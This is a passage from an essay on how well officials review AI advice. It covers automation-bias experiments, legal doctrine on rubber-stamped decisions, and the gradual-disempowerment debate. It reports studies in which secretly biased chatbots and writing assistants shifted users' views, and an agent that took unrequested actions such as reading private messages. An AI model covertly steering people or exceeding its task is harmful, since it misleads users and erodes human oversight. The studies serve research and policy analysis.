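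The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6%). The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. As in the Dutch experiments, neither group responded much to whether the adviser was a person or a program.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but this comparison can't establish that. The cadets had answered 77% of the practice questions correctly and the public 52%, and people who do little better than chance have good reason to take advice. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did.

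Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because it is based on about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

### Advice that changes the reviewer's own view

A diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of what the doctor wants, but a reviewer uses their own values to judge advice on how to spend public money, and the AI giving the advice may change those values.

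Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide the remaining budget among four services. Participants submitted a first allocation to a chatbot, discussed it, and then made a final one. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the money, in percentage points, for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot and Republicans who used the liberal one.

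| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

After a conversation of typically five messages, the Democrats would have moved about $8.4 million of a $100 million budget out of education and welfare. In each row, two of the four changes differed significantly from those with a neutral chatbot.

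About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This comparison had a small sample, and the researchers asked about bias only afterwards. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less influenced in a few of the tests. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different subjects, such as the safety of citizens or a more equitable society. The experiment used GPT-3.5, so the size of the effect may differ with current models.

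A writing assistant can influence people even when they don't ask for advice. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, some of them received suggestions in favour of it, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

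The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those who wrote without it did not. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports in its summary that most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Nobody has shown how long the change lasts.

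AI can have a much smaller effect when people only read its output. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with about 2,000 people, found that an AI summary above or among the search results moved readers towards its position. The summaries accounted for about 5% of the variation in attitudes and less than 2% of the variation in support for policies.

If an official drafts her reasons with a biased assistant, the figure she writes down before opening the memo may no longer be an independent check.

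### Approving a draft of one's own opinion

Many people judge an AI's draft by whether it expresses what they think. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well that works in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). In their main study, 1,501 British adults took positions on three political proposals and wrote a paragraph about each. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

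Writers edited 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. They rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions, on a 100-point scale, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they wouldn't want an AI to make them seem more extreme.

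This is fairly strong evidence of weak review, because each writer had their own paragraph to compare with the draft. But it doesn't show that the writers approved carelessly. The AI versions seemed clearer and much more informative, which the writers wanted, and about half of those who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better. A small change in tone may have been worth accepting for these improvements. The change could matter more for a minister who signs a consultation reply, since other people will take the text as her position.

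Warning people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help either. A system trained to select less distorting drafts reduced the problem, but people accepted its drafts less often. Röttger and colleagues also found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and considered their writing more persuasive, when the distortion was greater.

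### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as sending messages or buying tickets, and may ask for permission as it goes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

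Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones, so they distinguished between the two, though far from perfectly. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

Another 35 people first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action individually. In a third design, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the others to the user, and 54% of unrequested actions were blocked.

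It isn't clear why people who had set rules approved more. They saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them, so the 67% and the 40% come from somewhat different sets of decisions. They may also have felt that they had already been careful by choosing "ask". Participants in all three designs felt highly in control, which suggests that an official's sense of control is poor evidence of how well she reviews.

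Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a user might be glad to have $12 travel insurance they never asked for. But Yan had asked people beforehand how they wanted an agent to handle some of the actions. The outcomes matched those preferences only about three-quarters of the time, even for people who approved every action themselves.

### Why explanations can raise agreement without raising accuracy

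A model can write an equally fluent explanation for a right answer and a wrong one. If the reviewer takes fluency as a sign that the answer is right, explanations will make her follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. Whether that improves her decisions depends mainly on how often the model is right.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. A reviewer who follows 70% of its answers, but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, is right 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). If explanations lead her to follow 80%, she is right 65% of the time, even though her judgement has not improved. With an AI that is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in agreement would lower her accuracy from 46% to 44%.

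*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Participants made the right choice about whether to follow it in 61.8% of trials when they saw only its overall advice. With explanations and separate advice for each type of input, the figure rose to 66.9% because participants followed the AI more often. Across all versions, they overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice, so they could partly tell the two apart, but the extra information didn't make them better at it.

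*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when those answers cited sources or came with explanations that contradicted themselves. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work that found explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

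A line stating that the memo counted 20 years of benefits at a 2% discount rate is more useful to the flood official than a paragraph about why the wall is poor value. The paragraph gives her little to check, but she can respond to the line by objecting that the wall will last 50 years.

Making people slow down can fail in the opposite way. The same review describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures. Some saw a permanent warning, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some received advice that implied the answer without stating it. Warnings changed people's knowledge of the risk more than their behaviour. Extra effort could change how much people relied on the advice overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

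### Time, effort and accountability

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military which found that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot to attend to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An official who can approve a memo with a click but must write a page to reject it faces the same incentive.

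Experts are often less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and so had little reason to check anything. The few of the nine that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. The Pakistani doctors are a clear exception.

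A reviewer who forms her own view first can compare it with the advice, but she may still give it up. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about a municipal task before receiving advice. When two AI systems advised them, they gave their own forecast about a third of the weight, so someone who began with 90 and heard 150 from both systems would end up at about 130. Everyone in these two experiments answered before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done if they hadn't.

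Accountability seems to help when people must answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In a 2000 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who had to account for either. Reminding people of their responsibility may do less. In a test of AI-assisted hiring, people checked more after learning about errors in the system, but not after learning that they were responsible for the decision.

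### How far this applies to policy

Most of these experiments give one reviewer a task with a known right answer, in a session that lasts minutes or hours, so researchers can count how many wrong diagnoses a doctor accepted. By contrast, judging whether a 500-foot buffer is wrong requires deciding how much quiet is worth to the neighbours, and the buffer's effects may take years to appear. An official who changes her mind after reading a memo may have learned something or given in to the adviser.

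The medical trial also planted mistakes in half of one group's recommendations, far more than a good policy adviser should make. Rarer mistakes could be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. But long use might teach an official where her adviser tends to go wrong, and short experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

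Committee members may catch one another's mistakes, or each may assume that someone else has checked. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is one of the few experiments here with groups. Participants discussed US policy questions, such as facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, those who reflected with an AI's guidance changed their positions by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 in the control group. But the control group then moved by 0.70 points during the discussion, so other people influenced them more than the AI had influenced the AI-guided group. The researchers acknowledge that the AI-guided change could reflect either better thinking or steering by the AI.

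The negotiators who saw climate forecasts in Paris were real policymakers, but they only reported their beliefs and didn't approve anything. The budget task was closer to a policy decision, but the participants were members of the public playing mayor, and no city depended on their choices. These experiments make it reasonable to expect that officials will miss some errors and absorb some of an adviser's preferences, but their percentages don't estimate how often this happens.

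Real offices may also have fewer people to do the checking. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", saying the government no longer had the resources. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff. He was talking about IT work, not policy, and would let agents run alone only if they had minimal access and the networks were continuously monitored. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

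Staffing limits also affect policy review. If the US House's drafting office repeated its 2023–2024 workload with its current staff, each lawyer would handle about 385 bills over two years, or roughly three every four working days.

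## Whether deferring to a better adviser is a fault

A reviewer can do harm by rejecting good recommendations as well as by approving bad ones, and as advisers improve, she has more good ones to reject. This suggests an argument for routine approval:

1. What matters about a policy is how good its results are.
2. The adviser is right more often than the reviewer about which policy will have the best results.
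3. When the reviewer overrides the adviser, she therefore makes the results worse on average.
4. So she should approve its recommendations as a matter of routine.

If this is right, nominal review is the sensible choice, and an official who insists on her own judgement leaves the public worse off.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses a similar argument about belief. The argument is that if a source reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its answer, because anything less, such as weighing its answer against your own evidence, risks making you less accurate.

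### When overriding pays

Suppose each decision is a choice between two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. The adviser is right 90% of the time. The reviewer overrides 10% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones, so she has some ability to tell them apart. In 1,000 decisions, the adviser alone would get 900 right. The reviewer overrides 90 of those and corrects 30 of the other 100, which leaves 840 right. Her review lowers accuracy from 90% to 84%.

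If the adviser is right with probability p, review raises accuracy only when

(share of wrong answers overridden) / (share of right answers overridden) > p / (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy the right-hand side is 9, so she has to override wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she overrides correct ones. At 99% accuracy, the rate has to be more than 99 times as high. Having more than two options makes it harder still, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't tell her which of the others is correct.

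| Right answers overridden | Wrong answers overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| 10% | 30% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 30% | 92.1% |

The reviewer in the last row catches no more errors than the one in the second row, but she rarely overrides a good answer. She could be much less accurate than the adviser when working alone and still improve the results. So even if the adviser is better, overriding it doesn't necessarily make the results worse. That depends on when she overrides it, and the experiments suggest that many people do so at the wrong times.

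Lange proposes a rule that could help. The user defers by default but holds back in four situations: the question is outside the field where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user knows something the system plausibly didn't consider. The last situation would have applied to a Kingsland planner who knew that the city had no heavy industrial zone. Lange admits that the approach is demanding in practice, and a reviewer has to know her own city or subject well to notice when she should hold back.

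### Right about what

An adviser can be right 90% of the time only on questions that have a right answer. Over 50 years, the flood wall was worth its cost at a discount rate of 2% but not at 5%. Even perfect flood forecasts would not have shown which rate to use. An adviser's record on floods therefore gives no reason to accept its view of how much future residents matter, though it is a good reason to accept its flood forecasts.

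*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that trade-offs between values need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable. It warns of "values laundering", where an apparently neutral algorithm hides a moral choice. On this view, AI should set out who would gain and lose under each option and leave the choice to democratic institutions.

### Knowing which adviser is better

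A reviewer has to know which judge is better before she can defer to the better one, but if she could grade the adviser's answers herself, she would hardly need the adviser. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past records.

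A novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice that only one expert rebuts every objection. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing the subject. A chatbot can also give them for either side of an argument. Evidence of bias may be more useful. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

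Alvin Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice has for deciding whether to trust her. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things can earn the trust of people who don't understand her calculations. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more doubtful that novices can reliably decide which expert to believe.

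An adviser could build this kind of record on flood forecasts or tax revenues, but not on discount rates, and its advice about emissions may take a century to test. Even when the city builds the wall, nobody sees how it would have done without one. The reviewer may therefore have good evidence that the adviser is better at forecasting but very little that it is better at choosing policies.

### Shared errors and severe ones

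An official might feel reassured when other governments' advisers agree with hers. Goldman used probability theory to show when she should be. Suppose she starts out undecided about whether a policy would work. Her adviser says yes to 90% of policies that would work and to 10% of those that wouldn't. Its yes multiplies the odds by 9, so she should now be 90% confident. A second adviser's yes multiplies the odds again, by

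P(second says yes, given that the first did and the policy works) / P(second says yes, given that the first did and the policy fails)

If the second adviser is equally good and independent, this ratio is also 9, and her confidence rises to about 99%. If it copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from its agreement. She also learns nothing if it agrees with the first 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong.

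In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might add some evidence, for example by choosing carefully whom to follow. But if a hundred councils use the same chatbot because it came with their office software, they haven't made that choice.

Suppose each of those councils had relied on its own planner instead, and each planner was independently right 80% of the time. About 20 councils would get a given question wrong, and they could learn from the other 80. If all of them ask one model that is right 90% of the time and gives them all the same answer, there is a 90% chance that none is wrong and a 10% chance that they all are. The expected number of mistakes falls from 20 to 10, so the model is still the better choice if the harms add up. It may be the worse choice if the harms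 compound, as when neighbouring power grids fail together and none can help the others.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, however much it costs. Suppose that in 100 decisions the adviser makes ten mistakes, nine costing $1 million each and one costing $50 million, for a total of $59 million. The reviewer from the second row of the table changes nine right answers to wrong ones, which costs $9 million. She also catches 30% of the adviser's mistakes, which on average reduces their cost to $41.3 million. The total is now $50.3 million, so she saves nearly $9 million even though she lowers accuracy from 90% to 84%.

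This assumes that none of her own mistakes would do much harm. If she might reject a correct order to evacuate, the result could easily be reversed. Severe errors are therefore a reason to concentrate review on decisions where approving a bad recommendation would do much more harm than rejecting a good one. A good record is also limited evidence that an adviser avoids severe errors, since one that causes a disaster in 1% of its decisions has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 without one.

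### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that even if an adviser were wiser than any official, about values as well as facts, it wouldn't follow that the adviser should rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he says, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism was true.

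Estlund was answering a proposal to give more votes to people who understood economics. He holds that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of people, whose views are neither crazy nor vicious, could accept the claim to expertise. Reasonable citizens might worry that educated voters share a bias that nobody has identified yet, and that is enough to defeat the claim, even if they are wrong. They could have the same worry at least as easily about a model that a company trained in ways it doesn't fully disclose.

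*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply that people who know less may have no right to impose their incompetent decisions on others either. This reply counts against an official who overrides good advice on a whim, but it doesn't give the adviser any authority.

Who decides can also affect which policies are possible. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that a second-best choice from a good set of options can beat the best choice from a worse set. A plan to buy out flood-prone houses, for instance, might work only if the owners had a say in it.

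A defender of deference can reply that the official keeps her authority and uses it to follow good advice. Danaher's argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies even if she does. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because a legitimate procedure must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and this reliance leaves less room for both.

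Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks citizens subject to coercive laws are entitled to more than this kind of general explanation. Human review may not help, because the reviewer may be unable to understand the system either. If only specialists can understand it, everyone else has to trust the specialists, which brings back Estlund's problem.

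Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should refuse to use algorithms. Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and careful designers might make them less biased than officials. He accepts that citizens already depend on experts they don't understand, but calls this a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can. His requirement is demanding. Few people could explain how their central bank sets interest rates, yet most don't consider its decisions illegitimate for that reason.

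### What an open authorisation would say

A democracy can knowingly hand over a decision, as Britain seems to have done in 1998, when Parliament passed a law giving its central bank, the Bank of England, control of interest rates. The elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and Parliament can take back control of rates. The Bank's governor has to explain any miss of more than one percentage point in an open letter.

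If voters can accept this for a committee of economists, they could in principle accept it for a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will become better than people at running regulatory programmes or the US Federal Reserve. Societies would then have to decide how much human participation to keep even though it would worsen results, and some might reasonably decide to keep less.

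Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in the US law on government agencies, which often know more than the legislators who created them. Congress has to give an agency a principle to follow and must be especially explicit when it delegates major questions. Agencies have to consider public comments and give their true reasons, not plausible ones invented afterwards. Caputo was writing about the governance of AI itself, and he calls his analysis preliminary, but the same requirements make sense for other policies. An open authorisation to follow a model's advice would have to state at least:

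- which decisions it covers
- what the model should aim for, including the discount rate and whose losses count
- which model it is, and who may update or replace it
- who checks the results, and who answers for failures
- how people can object, and when the authorisation expires

The central bank is an unusually easy case because its main aim fits in one number, and the public finds out within a few years whether the bank has met it. An authorisation to pursue "good policy for Kingsland" would be so broad that the model would have to choose the aims as well, and nobody could later tell whether it had done what it was told.

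### Many small delegations

Delegations that are reasonable one at a time may be harmful together. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power, a process they called gradual disempowerment. In their scenario, institutions in the economy, culture and government replace people with AI wherever it does the job better, until those institutions no longer depend on people and stop serving them. In a passage that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, politicians still nominally make the decisions but increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

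A department might hand a model one more kind of decision each year, each time after the model wins a fair test. If experienced staff gradually leave and the department doesn't replace them, then by the tenth year the only alternative to the model is a few people who have never done the work, so the model wins easily. None of the ten tests measured the loss of the people who could have taken the work back. As with the old bridge in Romer and Rosenthal's example, the reviewer will accept more as the fallback gets worse.

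*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique that its author describes as rough notes, questions whether handing over decisions is bad. If AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it reliably serves people's interests, it could be much better than selfish and incompetent humans, and refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". The critique argues that the convincing versions of the danger depend on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining most of the power. It also argues that national leaders and heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI whether they were about to lose control and would have strong reasons to prevent it, and that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

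That reply is strong for leaders but weaker for everyone else, as the critique largely concedes by treating concentrated power as a real risk. The reply also depends on leaders being able to tell whether their AI is aligned, which is a harder version of Goldman's problem.

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance. People respond to new technology according to how they interpret it, and their response can slow it down or reverse it. This is plausible as history, and it makes an uninterrupted loss of power less likely. But people can resist a delegation only if they know about it, and they may not notice it if an official still signs every decision.

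### Delegation presented as review

Two city councils could follow the same model's advice on every building permit for a year and issue identical permits. One has passed a resolution to follow the model, stating the aims and a date to reconsider. The other votes on each permit, but its members approve whatever the model recommends. Residents of the first city can argue about the aims or demand a different model, while residents of the second believe that the people they elected have judged each permit.

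Goldman's ratio shows how little that belief is worth. If the members would approve a bad permit as readily as a good one, the ratio for their approval is 1, and their votes add no evidence that a permit is sound. The first council does not claim in its resolution to have checked each permit, so residents know they are relying on the model.

AI may also make the pretence more convincing. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) argues that agencies whose incentives stay the same may use AI to produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions, and that they may not have used the reasoning they present. In a note published with the essay, Caputo agrees that this could happen but suggests that Congress, courts and the public could also use AI to examine agencies' decisions.

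Even the Kingsland council member who praised the data centre ordinance didn't know who had put it together. This counts against the objection that nobody is deceived because everyone knows officials sign things they haven't read. The city could have openly let ChatGPT set its backflow fees, but it would then have had to explain to residents why they should pay $25 a year on a chatbot's recommendation.

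## What the law counts as a human decision

Residents who suspect that their officials approve whatever a model recommends can sometimes take them to court. Judges rarely ask whether the policy is good, but they may ask whether the person legally responsible for the decision actually made it. Courts faced this question long before AI, because officials have always relied on staff, consultants and outside experts. They usually hold that an official may take advice from almost anyone but may not hand over the decision, though it is much harder to tell from outside which of these happened.

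### The Secretary and the stockyards

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, capped the fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. A 1921 law required a "full hearing" before he could set fees. The agents brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the agents were entitled to prove this and, if they did, to have the order set aside. An official who makes findings "must consider and appraise the evidence which justifies them". Later courts often quote a shorter version from the same ruling, "The one who decides must hear." Wallace could still let his staff sift the evidence for him. The Court left open whether he could have given an assistant the whole job, but the assistant would then have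 had to make the order. In this case, an assistant had heard the arguments but taken no responsibility for the result.

Wallace then testified candidly about how he had made his decision. The record had about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics, all gathered before he took office. He had read parts of it to get the general idea, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed the 180 proposed findings with officials from the bureau that wrote them. He changed a few fees and signed the order. When asked whether the order was his own conclusion, he said it represented his "own independent reactions to the findings" of his staff.

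The government's lawyers argued that his changes to three of the most important fees proved independent judgement. The agents replied that the changes proved nothing, and that his position would have been no better even if he had filled in a blank schedule himself. That seems right to me, since anyone can change a number without looking at the evidence for it.

The Court didn't settle that dispute. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), it assumed Wallace had understood the evidence well enough and agreed that judges shouldn't probe his mental processes. It struck down the order because his staff had in effect prosecuted the agents and then written the findings, which the agents didn't see until the order arrived. Five weeks later, when it refused to rehear the case, the Court explained the ruling differently, saying Wallace had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of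 the evidence". It is therefore still unclear how much reading would have been enough.

The last ruling, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), made it harder to find out how an official reached a decision. The Secretary had again set fees for the years in dispute, at the same level, and the agents had questioned him about how he studied the record and consulted his staff. The Court held that the trial court should not have allowed those questions. Later cases allow such questions when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

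An American official in this position must therefore consider the evidence, but a challenger usually can't ask her whether she did. The government warned in 1936 that letting every losing party question the people who signed could paralyse agencies, and it was probably right. But this rule also means that nominal review can pass as substantive review if the official doesn't disclose it. The duty to consider evidence also came from a law that required a hearing, and much policymaking has no such requirement.

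### Advice from outsiders

Wallace's advisers were his own staff, whereas a company's chatbot looks more like an outsider. The leading US case on outsiders is United States Telecom Association v. FCC, a 2004 federal appeals court decision. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks the established phone companies had to lease to competitors. For some parts, the FCC let state regulators decide, market by market, whether competitors needed access.

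The court struck this down. It held that an agency can normally pass decisions to its own staff but needs permission from Congress to pass them to outsiders. When outsiders decide, the public may lose track of who is responsible, and the outsiders may not share the agency's aims. The agency may still ask outsiders for facts and advice, but it must make the final decision itself. It can't rubber-stamp their decision or rely on a vague claim that it kept the last word.

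This is close to a ban on nominal review. But the FCC had handed over its decisions openly, so the court didn't have to say how to recognise a rubber-stamped decision. An agency that approves a recommendation and adds a few paragraphs of reasons would probably pass. Whether a language model is an outside party is also unsettled. If a court treated it as a tool, like a spreadsheet, the stricter rule for outsiders wouldn't apply.

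### Rules with an unknown author

US courts start from a presumption of regularity, which *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes as the assumption that the government "follows the rules and tells the truth". Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that AI undermines the basis for this presumption. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), agencies are using AI to write regulations but don't say which ones, and nobody can reliably detect AI text. Someone who wants to challenge rules because a model wrote them therefore can't tell which ones to contest. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help, but calls policy decisions "human terrain".

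The public has never known who drafts which parts of agency rules. *Rulemaking by Contract*, a study based on a survey and interviews with 45 officials, contractors and experts, found that contractors were involved in almost every part of rulemaking. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter warned that relying on contractors could put rules at legal risk, though some agencies use them because they are short of staff. In *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers*, Brown (2016) argued that the Constitution does little to limit this practice, because the doctrine that limits delegation applies to what Congress gives agencies, not to what agencies pass on to private parties.

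A court can strike down a badly reasoned rule whoever wrote it, so authorship hardly matters when the reasons are bad. But when a model has written good reasons that no official ever held, reviewing those reasons doesn't help the challenger, who would need to see the drafts.

Federal agencies may not have kept their AI prompts and answers. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, told agencies that using AI doesn't by itself create a record. An official cited in Will (2026), *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, said more than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI by then. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a prompt is likely to be a record if someone saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official business.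 An answer that the agency saves and uses is also likely to be a record. Answers that nobody acts on and rough drafts that nobody circulates are probably not records. A chat stored only on the vendor's servers isn't necessarily a record either.

Agencies can also destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If an official asks a chatbot for a draft rule, then saves, circulates and edits it, the draft is probably a record, but the agency may be free to delete it once the rule is finished. Other rules cover the duty to preserve evidence for lawsuits. The guidance doesn't require an agency to tell the public that a model wrote a rule. Kingsland's sessions became known only because the city manager still had them and handed them over.

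*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, first posted in February 2026, proposes a fuller record as part of a "scrutable" state, one that outsiders can understand and hold to account. An agency that adopted an AI system to make rules or decide cases would have to publish a dossier stating whether the system advises or decides, whether a person reviews every output, and whether reviewers actually use their discretion. The dossier would also log changes to the system, and an update that significantly altered outcomes would require public notice. Courts would defer to agencies whose systems had passed an independent audit and be more sceptical of other agencies.

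The proposal is right to treat explanations written after the fact as unreliable, but most of the dossier describes the system rather than any particular decision. An agency could audit its chatbot thoroughly and still publish a draft that nobody had read, and an official who used a free chatbot account at home might never trigger the requirement. The paper also concedes that if the cost of audits grows as fast as the complexity of the systems, the dossier will just be more paperwork.

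### European tests of human involvement

European law addresses human involvement more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 say that an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee simply click "approve", because human oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, but a reviewer who meets these conditions can still approve every recommendation.

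The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave a lender a poor score for a woman seeking a loan, and the lender turned her down. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her an outline and withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

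The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The judges also thought SCHUFA's interpretation would leave a gap in protection. The lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it because, formally, it hadn't made a decision.

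Of all these rules, this one comes closest to testing whether the human would have approved a different recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority, not just the lender's formal authority. But it set no threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores is presumably covered, and one that refuses 60% may not be. Like the override rate, the test can't distinguish copying from independent agreement.

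Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore, override or stop it. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Drafting general policy isn't on the list of high-risk uses. An override button does little for a reviewer who sees no reason to press it, and the experiments suggest that telling people about this bias often changes little.

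### British tests

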